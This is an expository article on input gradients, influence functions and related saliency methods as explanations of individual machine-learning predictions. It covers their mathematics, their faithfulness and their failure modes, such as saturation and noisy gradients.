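# Influence functions and input gradients as explanations of single predictions

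## Two ways to ask what a prediction depends on

Input gradients and influence functions are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both calculate how the prediction would respond to a very small change. An input gradient gives the response to a change in the input, such as a slightly brighter pixel in a photograph that the model has labelled "horse". An influence function gives the response to a change in the training data, such as a slightly greater weight on one of the training photographs. Statisticians have used influence functions on regression models since about 1980, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

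The models being explained are black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one whose owner keeps it secret. Gradients and influence functions deal with the first kind. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and still be unable to tell from them why it classified a photograph as a horse. Secrecy would rule out most of these methods, since they need the weights to compute derivatives.

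Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe such a model, the winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. Organisers and entrants missed this for years. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so a high test score could not reveal the fault, but an explanation of a single prediction could reveal it by highlighting the watermark.

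A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as a typical request for a local explanation; the answer need not reveal how the bank's model treats anyone else. Its example of a global explanation is the SIR model of epidemics, a few differential equations from which one can calculate the course of any outbreak the model covers. Nobody has such equations for a deep network, so most work on explaining these networks is local. Combining local explanations can still reveal broader patterns in a model's behavior. In one project reported by Samek and Müller, researchers clustered the explanations of many "horse" predictions and found four strategies, two of which relied on the watermark.

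### A small classifier

Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, build a classifier small enough to describe completely. Ten points on a map stand for oil-drilling sites, labelled category A if drilling succeeded and category B if it did not. The classifier must assign a category to a newly proposed site. A model's features are the numbers that go into it, here the two map coordinates. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, counts 30,000 features in a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, because each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value.

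The network computes its answer from the features through a few layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The drilling network has only 23 parameters, which would fit on two printed lines, but a reader still could not tell from them why the network puts a particular site in category A.

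Training is the choice of parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's output for an example lies from the right label, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the ten sites as small as possible. Large networks get there by following a gradient. The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each quantity on which the function depends, and each derivative gives the rate at which the function rises when that quantity alone increases. For a small change $\Delta p$ in the parameters $p$, Higham and Higham write

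$$\mathrm{Cost}(p+\Delta p) \approx \mathrm{Cost}(p) + \nabla \mathrm{Cost}(p)^{T}\Delta p ,$$

where $\nabla \mathrm{Cost}(p)$ is the gradient and the neglected terms are of the order of the square of the change. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training repeats such steps many times. Explanations by derivative use the same kind of approximation, and it has the same limit there: the error vanishes as the change shrinks to nothing, and for a large change the formula guarantees nothing at all.

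The drilling network has an older design than most networks on which researchers have tested explanations. In the newer design, the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2 for category A and 0 for category B become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.13 if the site belongs to A and 2.13 if it belongs to B.

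*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. For the logit of category A, the derivative is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 if the site belongs to A and 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 if it belongs to B. Its magnitude is therefore more than seven times as large when the network is badly wrong as when it is right. This gradient passes back from the logits to the parameters, and influence functions use it to measure the effect of single examples.

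The other difference is the nonlinear function. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. A network of such units is piecewise linear. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains that, around almost any input, each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, where the weights are the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. If the input moves far enough, some unit switches on or off and a different set of weights applies.

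The two gradients discussed so far are easy to confuse. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, with the data held fixed, whereas the input gradient is taken with respect to the features, with the parameters held fixed.

Influence functions also need a measure of curvature. For a model with a single parameter $\theta$, the slope of the training loss is zero at the minimum, and the second derivative describes how steeply the loss rises on either side. If the loss near the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$, the second derivative is $c$, and a small change to the data that adds 0.1 to the slope everywhere moves the minimum by $0.1/c$. The shift is 0.01 when the curve is sharp, with $c = 10$, and 1 when it is shallow, with $c = 0.1$. With many parameters, the second derivative becomes a matrix, the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. The drilling network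 has 23 parameters, so its Hessian has 529 entries.

### Two questions and two derivatives

A prediction depends on the input and on the parameters, and the parameters in turn depend on the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this in one line,

$$Y = \mathrm{Model}\big(X;\, \theta(X^{\mathrm{tr}})\big),$$

where $Y$ is the prediction, $X$ the input, $\theta$ the parameters and $X^{\mathrm{tr}}$ the training data. One can hold the trained network fixed and ask which features of this input mattered. One can also hold the input fixed and ask which training examples mattered. When Koh and Liang took up the question about training examples, they observed that earlier work had explained predictions in terms of a given model and had left open where the model came from.

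Both questions make sense for a proposed drilling site. We can move the site slightly east and see whether the score for category A goes up, or we can change the record of past drilling. Higham and Higham changed the record by adding one more failed site, at (0.3, 0.7), and retrained the network to see the effect. Such a change can alter the category of a proposed site near the boundary between categories, even if the site itself hasn't moved.

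Brute force can answer either question, but it takes a lot of computation. To find out which features mattered, one can blank out each feature in turn and run the network again, which means 30,000 runs for Hanada's small photograph. To find out which examples mattered, one can delete each example in turn and retrain on the rest, a procedure known as leave-one-out retraining. This is impractical for the most widely used version of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images according to Mucsányi and colleagues, because each image would require its own training run.

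Derivatives avoid the repetition. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that gradient methods need only one or a few passes forward and backward through the network, however many features there are. For training examples, we vary the weight of one example in the average loss. Each of the ten drilling sites ordinarily counts for one tenth. If one site counts for $1/10 + \epsilon$ instead, the lowest point of the loss shifts, which changes the parameters and therefore the prediction. The influence function is the rate at which the prediction changes at $\epsilon = 0$, and we can estimate it with the Hessian, without retraining.

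Zhang and colleagues argue that methods for features and methods for training data differ mainly in what they vary, and that separate research communities have developed their own vocabularies for much the same techniques. The parallel holds for the mathematics but is looser for what is explained, because changing a pixel affects one prediction, whereas changing the weight of a training example produces a slightly different model, which affects all its predictions.

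### Three things a reader may want

Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a woman a loan. She may want to know how her score would change if her income were a penny higher. She may also ask what would have happened if her income were ten thousand pounds higher, or if the bank had never trained the model on some faulty record. Or she may want the reason for the refusal, meaning which facts the model used and how it combined them. A penny is close enough to an infinitesimal change, one so small that the first derivative predicts its effect exactly in the limit, for a derivative to answer the first question. Adding ten thousand pounds or deleting a record is a finite change. Whether a derivative helps with those questions, or with the reason for the refusal, depends on the model.

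In a linear model, the score is a sum in which each feature contributes its value times a coefficient, so the coefficients fully explain how the model reached its score. If a feature's coefficient is 3, increasing the feature by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the score, and increasing it by 10 adds 30. Even so, Mucsányi and colleagues point out that "importance" can mean two things in such a model. A black pixel with a coefficient of 3 has the value 0 and contributes 3 × 0 = 0 to the score, yet brightening it slightly would raise the score at a rate of 3.

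Even with a single ReLU, the effect of an infinitesimal change may not predict the effect of a finite one. Suppose a logit equals $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and the feature $x$ is 0.5. The derivative is zero, so an infinitesimal change has no effect, but raising $x$ to 3 raises the logit from 0 to 4. Influence functions have a similar problem. Deleting one of $n$ examples removes its whole weight of $1/n$, but the derivative describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change in that weight. Koh and Liang therefore checked their estimates against actual retraining.

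The model's reason for a prediction is a separate question. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that a gradient explains a variation in the output, but not the output itself. For a car detector, it shows people what would make an image more or less a car, when they probably wanted to know what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph in which yellow flowers cover part of a rooster. The network labels the photograph correctly. Its score is sensitive to the flower pixels because certain changes to them would reveal more of the rooster, but yellow flowers are not evidence that a picture contains a rooster.

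Finite changes do not settle the reason for a prediction either. If an image contains two features and either is enough for the label, removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Zhang and colleagues point out that direct removal misses interactions between features, and that leave-one-out retraining likewise misses interactions between training examples.

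We therefore need experiments to find out how much we can learn from the effect of a tiny change about finite changes and about the model's reason. This question applies to all the evidence on input gradients, influence functions and Grad-CAM, a method related to input gradients that uses a gradient at an inner layer of the network.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

Such experiments need a standard for judging explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge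 may be worse off than with no explanation, because the decision then relies on reasoning the model didn't use.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject judging an explanation by whether it looks right to people, because anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not have needed the explanation. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation. As a counterexample, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at any answer.

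This confusion is especially likely with saliency maps, which score each pixel or region of an image by its supposed importance for a prediction. Rudin reproduces two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the husky map would probably find it persuasive.

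Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. She mainly criticizes explanations that consist of a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first. For example, a model that predicts arrests might use only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. An imitation might use race instead and still agree with the original nearly every time. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that every explanation loses information. They conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. They add that a claim that a model is simple enough to understand also needs testing.

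Their graded standard suits derivatives better than Rudin's objection does. An input gradient is computed from the network's own weights rather than from an imitation of the network, and it is correct as a statement about an infinitesimal change. It can mislead when someone reads it as a statement about a finite change or about the model's reason for a prediction. The size of the error is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. A common proxy is to erase the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this test assumes that the features contribute independently, which they often do not in a deep network.

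## The input gradient as a description of the model near one input

Let $f(x)$ be one output of a trained network, such as the logit for "horse", and let $x$ be the list of features that make up the input. If we change the input by a small amount $\delta$, the input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ predicts the new output through the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta ,$$

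where the dot means that we multiply each feature's derivative by the change in that feature and add up the results.

Backpropagation computes the gradient. Take a network with two features and two ReLU units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\qquad f=2h_1+3h_2 .$$

At the input (1, 0.8), the two sums are 0.8 and −0.6, so the first unit is on, the second is off and the logit is 1.6. Backpropagation finds the logit's derivatives with respect to both features in a single backward pass, multiplying by the slope at each step from the logit to the input. The logit's derivative is 2 with respect to $h_1$ and 3 with respect to $h_2$. The ReLU's slope is 1 at the first unit and 0 at the second, so only the 2 passes back. The first unit gives both features a weight of 1, so the input gradient is (2, 2). Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the logit, which matches the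 gradient.

### From explanation vectors to saliency maps

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of a class's probability, which they called an explanation vector. They noted that influence functions in statistics deal with removing a data point, whereas an explanation vector describes how the prediction changes when the point moves.

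Their main test used a model that predicts, from counts of 142 molecular substructures, whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, whose predicted probability varies smoothly with the input, on 2,000 compounds and calculated gradients for another 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to cause mutations and that five others counteract them. When all 142 features were ranked by average derivative, nine of the ten harmful substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, which few compounds contained, ranked 81st. The five protective substructures had a mean rank of 138.

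These averages would have hidden an exception for steroids. The epoxide, one of the harmful substructures, had a positive derivative in almost all the non-steroids that contained it, but a slightly negative one in almost all the steroids. The local explanations reflected a real exception, since chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

This agreement with chemistry suggests that the model had learned something true and that the gradients showed it. If the gradients had disagreed with chemistry, nobody could have told whether the model or the explanation was wrong. The features were also counts of substructures such as epoxides, which change only by whole numbers. When Baehrens and colleagues concluded that adding a harmful substructure would raise the predicted probability, they were using a derivative to predict a finite change.

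One experiment used finite changes, moving images of handwritten twos and eights in equal steps along their explanation vectors. Some twos turned into eights, but other images never reached the opposite class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep image network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, so they replaced it with its first-order Taylor approximation at a given photograph, whose weights are the input gradient. Each pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. They took the largest absolute value of the three, which gave a saliency map with one number per pixel.

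Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in a competition to draw boxes around objects. A segmentation program started from the most salient pixels and spread over areas of similar colour. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on more than image labels. This is a good result for a network that wasn't trained to locate anything, although the segmentation program contributed to it. But a map can find the object without being faithful to the model. For the "horse" classifier that relied on a copyright watermark, a faithful map would have highlighted the watermark instead of the horse.

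*Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) presented the gradient as the counterpart of a regression coefficient. In linear regression, a feature's coefficient is the derivative of the prediction with respect to that feature. A neural network has no such coefficients, but we can still compute the derivative of its prediction with respect to each feature.

Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using only a list of which words each review contained. He then averaged each word's derivative over 25,000 test reviews. "Excellent" averaged 0.096 and "worst" averaged −0.160. He classified each review by adding up the averages for its words and checking whether the sum was positive. This rule agreed with the network on 24,907 reviews, or 99.6%.

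A word is either in a review or not, so any change to the input is finite, but derivatives still predicted the effects of such changes well here. Hechtlinger attributed this to the network having learned an almost linear function, although its design allowed much more complicated ones. In a less linear model, an average derivative can hide the kind of reversal that Baehrens and colleagues found in steroids.

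### One linear rule per region

The best argument that a gradient describes the rule a model applies near an input comes from ReLU networks. In the two-unit network above, the second unit is off when $x_1$ is less than $2x_2$. While it is off and the first unit is on, the logit is $2x_1+2x_2-2$, so the gradient (2, 2) gives the exact weights that the network applies to every input in that region.

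The rule changes at the edge of the region. If we hold $x_1$ at 1 and lower $x_2$ from 0.8, the second unit switches on at 0.5 and the logit becomes $5x_1-4x_2-2$. At $x_2=0.2$ the logit is 2.2, whereas extrapolating from the old gradient gives 0.4. The derivative for the second feature has changed from 2 to −4, so the feature now counts against the class instead of for it.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that every such network is a collection of linear classifiers, each of which applies in its own region of the input space. If we fix which units are on and which are off, each layer computes a linear function of the layer before, so the logits are linear functions of the input. The condition that a given unit is on or off is then a linear inequality in the features, so the inputs that meet all these conditions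 form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

Chu and colleagues worked out these classifiers for small networks trained on pictures of clothes. One network had ten hidden units and learned to tell ankle boots from bags. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns of on and off, but the training images produced only 78. A network of the same size that learned to tell coats from pullovers used 23. About half of the test images had exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. Networks with thousands of units allow vastly more patterns, so we can't assume that their regions are as large.

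Even inside its region, the gradient omits the constant, which is −2 in the first rule above, and doesn't show why the input falls under this rule and not another. Chu and colleagues explain the latter separately, by listing the features that define the sides of the polytope.

### Gradients, LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

Another way to describe a model near an input is to fit a simple model to its behaviour there. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including the input gradient, can all be seen as doing this. Each one looks for the simple model

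$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the simple model $g$ is from the network $f$ after that change. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the changes they consider, and in the loss.

| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Random noise, in the limit of zero size | The network's gradients |
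| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a fixed size | The network's gradients |
| C-LIME | Random noise of a fixed size | The network's outputs |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Zeros in place of random sets of features | The network's outputs |
| Occlusion | Changes to one feature at a time | The network's outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling of the whole input between zero and full size | The network's gradients |
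| Gradient × Input | Scaling of the whole input by almost nothing | The network's gradients |

Methods can give different results at the same input and all be correct, because they describe the model over different neighbourhoods of that input. For example, the logit $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has an input gradient of zero at $x=0.5$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 16% of the copies are above 1, where the slope is 2, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.32.

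Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for choosing between methods, which they call model recovery. If the network is a linear model, the explanation should return that model. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet the requirement for continuous features. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the value of its feature. The researchers checked this on a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Over 100 test cases, input gradients and SmoothGrad matched the regression weights, while LIME and the other methods that multiply by the feature value did not.

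Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of importance, the coefficient and the contribution, and the requirement favours the coefficient. Someone who wants to know how much each feature added to a score has reason to prefer the contribution.

Han and colleagues also prove a theorem they call "no free lunch". Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. The proof finds an input where the explanation has a large error and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. For a linear network $d$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't limit how well an explanation can fit. In the two-unit network, the gradient (2, 2) is perfect at (1, 0.8) and badly wrong at (1, 0.2).

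In practice, the theorem means that testing explanations by erasing features favors methods built on erasure. Han and colleagues took a network with three hidden layers, altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. A good ranking should produce little change. Input gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the alteration was random noise, while LIME, Occlusion and the other methods did best when the features were set to zero. Grad-CAM falls outside this framework.

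### The gradient and the decision boundary

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) go further in *Right for the Right Reasons*, writing that the gradient is normal (perpendicular) to the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another. If this were true everywhere, we could use the gradient at any input to tell which way the boundary runs.

The gradient is normal to the level set through the input, which is the set of inputs with the same output. Moving along the level set leaves the output unchanged, so $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ is zero for a small step $\delta$ along it. The level set is the decision boundary only if the input lies on the boundary. For other inputs, the gradient may not be perpendicular to the decision boundary.

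Suppose a model puts an input in category A when $x_1^2-x_2$ is positive. At the input (2, 0), the gradient is (4, −1), which makes the first feature look four times as important as the second. At the nearest point on the boundary, about (0.84, 0.70), the gradient is (1.67, −1), and the first feature looks less than twice as important. The gradient at (2, 0) would therefore mislead someone looking for the smallest change that alters the decision.

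The input gradient can be normal to the decision boundary even when the input is away from it. All the level sets within one linear region of a ReLU network are parallel, so the gradient is also normal to any stretch of the boundary in the same region. With several classes, we also have to choose the right output to differentiate. The boundary between "horse" and "cow" lies where their logits are equal, so its normal is the gradient of the difference between them. A change that raises both logits equally doesn't bring the input closer to the boundary.

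### Training against forbidden features

Ross and colleagues used gradients to change what a network relies on. For each training example $n$ and feature $d$, they set $A_{nd}$ to 1 if the network ought to ignore that feature and to 0 otherwise. They then added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^{2},$$

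where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the forbidden features have large derivatives.

The gradient penalty uses the logarithms of the class probabilities because they worked best in practice, and a two-class network suggests why. If the network gives one class a probability $p$, the gradient of that probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At $p=0.99$, this factor is only 0.0099. The factor for the sum of the two log probabilities is $1-2p$, which is −0.98 at the same $p$, so the penalty remains strong for confident predictions, although it vanishes at $p=0.5$.

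The penalty requires a gradient for every example throughout training, so speed matters. On images of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues computed a gradient in 0.000045 seconds and a LIME explanation in 1.54 seconds.

Those digits came from MNIST, a standard collection, and their small network reached 96% test accuracy on it. For the main experiment, they added a grey patch to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy rose to 99.6% on the training images and fell to 55% on the test images. Penalising gradients on the patches returned test accuracy to the level for ordinary MNIST.

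In a second experiment, they joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that either could predict the label. The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but only 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test examples. Gradients correctly showed that the network depended on the flowers, while LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without the flower measurements.

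A third dataset consisted of tiny colour images with two rules that each gave the right label. One was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising gradients at the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 when every training batch included some of them.

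These experiments are better evidence for gradients than agreement with chemistry or with the outlines of objects, because the researchers intervened and then measured behaviour. They penalised derivatives at the training inputs, and the network stopped responding to finite changes in the patches. This makes mathematical sense, because the difference between a network's outputs for two shades of grey is the accumulated effect of its derivatives at all the shades in between. If those derivatives are all close to zero, the output can't change much.

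This argument depends on the test accuracy, because one can change a network's logit gradients without changing its predictions. The experiments also don't show that someone looking at an ordinary gradient map would find an unknown shortcut, since Ross and colleagues had planted the shortcuts and knew which features to forbid.

For cases where nobody knows which features a network should ignore, they proposed training one network, forbidding the features where its gradients are largest, and then training another. On the digits with patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but after further repetitions some networks began using the patches again. An expert would still have to decide which of the resulting networks made correct predictions for good reasons.

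*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) later extended this kind of training by penalising the gradients of all features at once. This made networks more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. It protected them at least as well as training on such examples did. The Taylor expansion predicts some benefit of this kind, because a small change to the input has little effect where the gradient is small.

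Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, trained vision models to imitate human explanations and found that their accuracy rose. He also tested saliency maps and similar explanations with real users. The explanations helped users find biases in simple settings, such as one involving a grey patch, but were of little use for understanding models in complex settings.

A penalty at the training inputs can also miss a feature that the network still uses. If the forbidden feature $x$ affects a logit through $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and its value in a training example is 0.5, the penalty is zero, although the logit still depends on $x$ above 1. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses this problem by penalising the largest gradient that occurs when the forbidden features change by up to some small amount $\epsilon$:

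$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\ \big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|_2 ,$$

where $m$ marks the forbidden features and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the search reaches values of $x$ above 1, finds the slope of 2 and penalises it. With $\epsilon=0.4$ it still finds nothing. Computing the maximum exactly is intractable for complex networks, so in practice this form of training relies on approximations.

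## When a tiny change misleads about a real one

Someone who sees a bright pixel in a gradient map usually concludes that the pixel helps to explain the prediction. The map establishes only that the output is sensitive to an infinitesimal change in the pixel. To get from there to an explanation, one has to assume four more things:

1. Removing the feature has about the effect that the derivative predicts.
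2. A feature to which the output is sensitive also contributed to the output for this input.
3. The derivative would be much the same for an input that looks identical.
4. The derivative measures changes that occur in real inputs.

Each assumption can fail in an ordinary network, and researchers have responded to the failures with new methods that have costs of their own.

### Saturation

A derivative is a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature when the output has levelled off, or saturated. An example is the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$ at the input (1, 1), where each feature is a piece of evidence that is enough on its own. A network with a single ReLU can compute this function as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$.

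At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either feature doesn't affect the output and the gradient is (0, 0). Setting one feature to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output at 1, as the gradient predicts. But setting both to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, which the gradient misses. Someone who used the gradient to judge which features mattered would wrongly conclude that neither did.

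Large image networks saturate too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* examines a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. When the researchers scaled the photograph's brightness up from black, the probability jumped at low brightness and was nearly flat above 20%. The gradient at the original photograph was therefore tiny. Multiplying each pixel's derivative by its value and summing the products gave only 0.000046, and the map highlighted pixels below a bridge that seemed irrelevant to the label.

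Some of this flatness comes from the softmax, so differentiating before the softmax reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The factor $p(1-p)$, which shrinks the gradients of confident predictions, is only about 0.000039 here. Dividing the predicted fall of 0.000046 by this factor gives the fall that a gradient of the log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, would predict between the photograph and a black image, which is about 1.2. The actual fall in the log odds is more than 10, since the black image scores close to zero.

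### One gradient for every input

Saturation hides features that matter, but a gradient can also be large for a feature that contributed nothing. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ has the gradient $w$ at every input. A linear robin detector would have the same gradient map whether the image showed a robin, an empty sky or a black square. The map describes the detector correctly, but it can't show what mattered in a particular image, because it doesn't depend on the image.

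In a nonlinear network the gradient varies with the input, which makes the problem smaller, but Fong and Vedaldi argue that it doesn't go away. They think the problem can explain why gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses where the image contains no obvious information. The problem applies in full inside a single linear region of a ReLU network, where every input has the same gradient.

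Fong and Vedaldi trace the trouble to the kind of change that the gradient measures, which is a shift of any pixel in any direction. Someone who asks what mattered in a photograph wants to know what happens when part of the photograph disappears. To model this, they multiply each pixel by a number $m_i$ that is 1 when the pixel is intact and 0 when it is gone. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to these numbers, with every pixel intact, is

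$$\left.\frac{\partial f(x\odot m)}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=(1,\ldots,1)} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is gradient times input. For a linear model it gives each pixel's exact contribution, $w_i x_i$.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the result depend on which colour has the value 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the ball can never appear in the map. If white were 0, the background would vanish instead. The paper also warns that the multiplication copies the image's edges into the map, which then looks sharper whether or not the gradient has any edges. Gradient times input doesn't help with saturation either, since it is still (0, 0) at (1, 1) in the example above.

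### Gradients that change between identical-looking inputs

The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, can change from 11 to −9 when $x$ moves by about 0.003. The derivative is correct at each point but almost useless for describing how $f$ behaves over any distance one would care about.

Deep networks can have gradients like this. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), as standard feedforward networks get deeper, their gradients look more and more like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. This happens much less in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

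Smilkov and colleagues looked for such fluctuations in an image classifier. They added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially relative to the largest derivative in the image.

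Their remedy was SmoothGrad. With $n$ noisy copies of the input, its average is

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\xi_k),\qquad \xi_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The maps looked best when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible gain. In a sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps.

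Smilkov and colleagues judged coherence by eye because they knew of no way to measure a map's quality. They acknowledged that the speckle in a plain gradient map might be meaningless local variation, or might be faithful if the network does rely on scattered pixels. If it is faithful, SmoothGrad would replace a correct map with a less accurate but more convincing one. Display choices also affect how a map looks. A few derivatives are so large that the rest of the map may come out almost black unless those values are capped.

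SmoothGrad also gives up some of the gradient's precision about one input, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, and its user has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. The noise can push pixels outside the range an image file allows. For a fully white pixel, this happens in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range images as a separate source of noise and puts its share at up to 12.6%.

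Averaging over a neighbourhood fixes saturation only if the neighbourhood extends past the flat part. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each feature, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 has a sum below 1. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad would almost certainly return (0, 0).

### Changes that real inputs never undergo

Suppose two features always have equal values in real data, and a network has learned $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+50(x_1-x_2)$. On every real input the second term is zero, so the output is $x_1$ and rises at a rate of 1 as the features rise together. The gradient is (51, −50), so the second feature seems to count heavily against the class. These two derivatives nearly cancel when both features change together. Each one alone describes the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which never happens in real data.

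Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but a gradient map has a separate derivative for each pixel, as if each could change alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient is a useful stand-in for a larger change only if the model is roughly linear over that change or robust to unrealistic data. Standard training does not encourage either property, and users may be unable to check for them.

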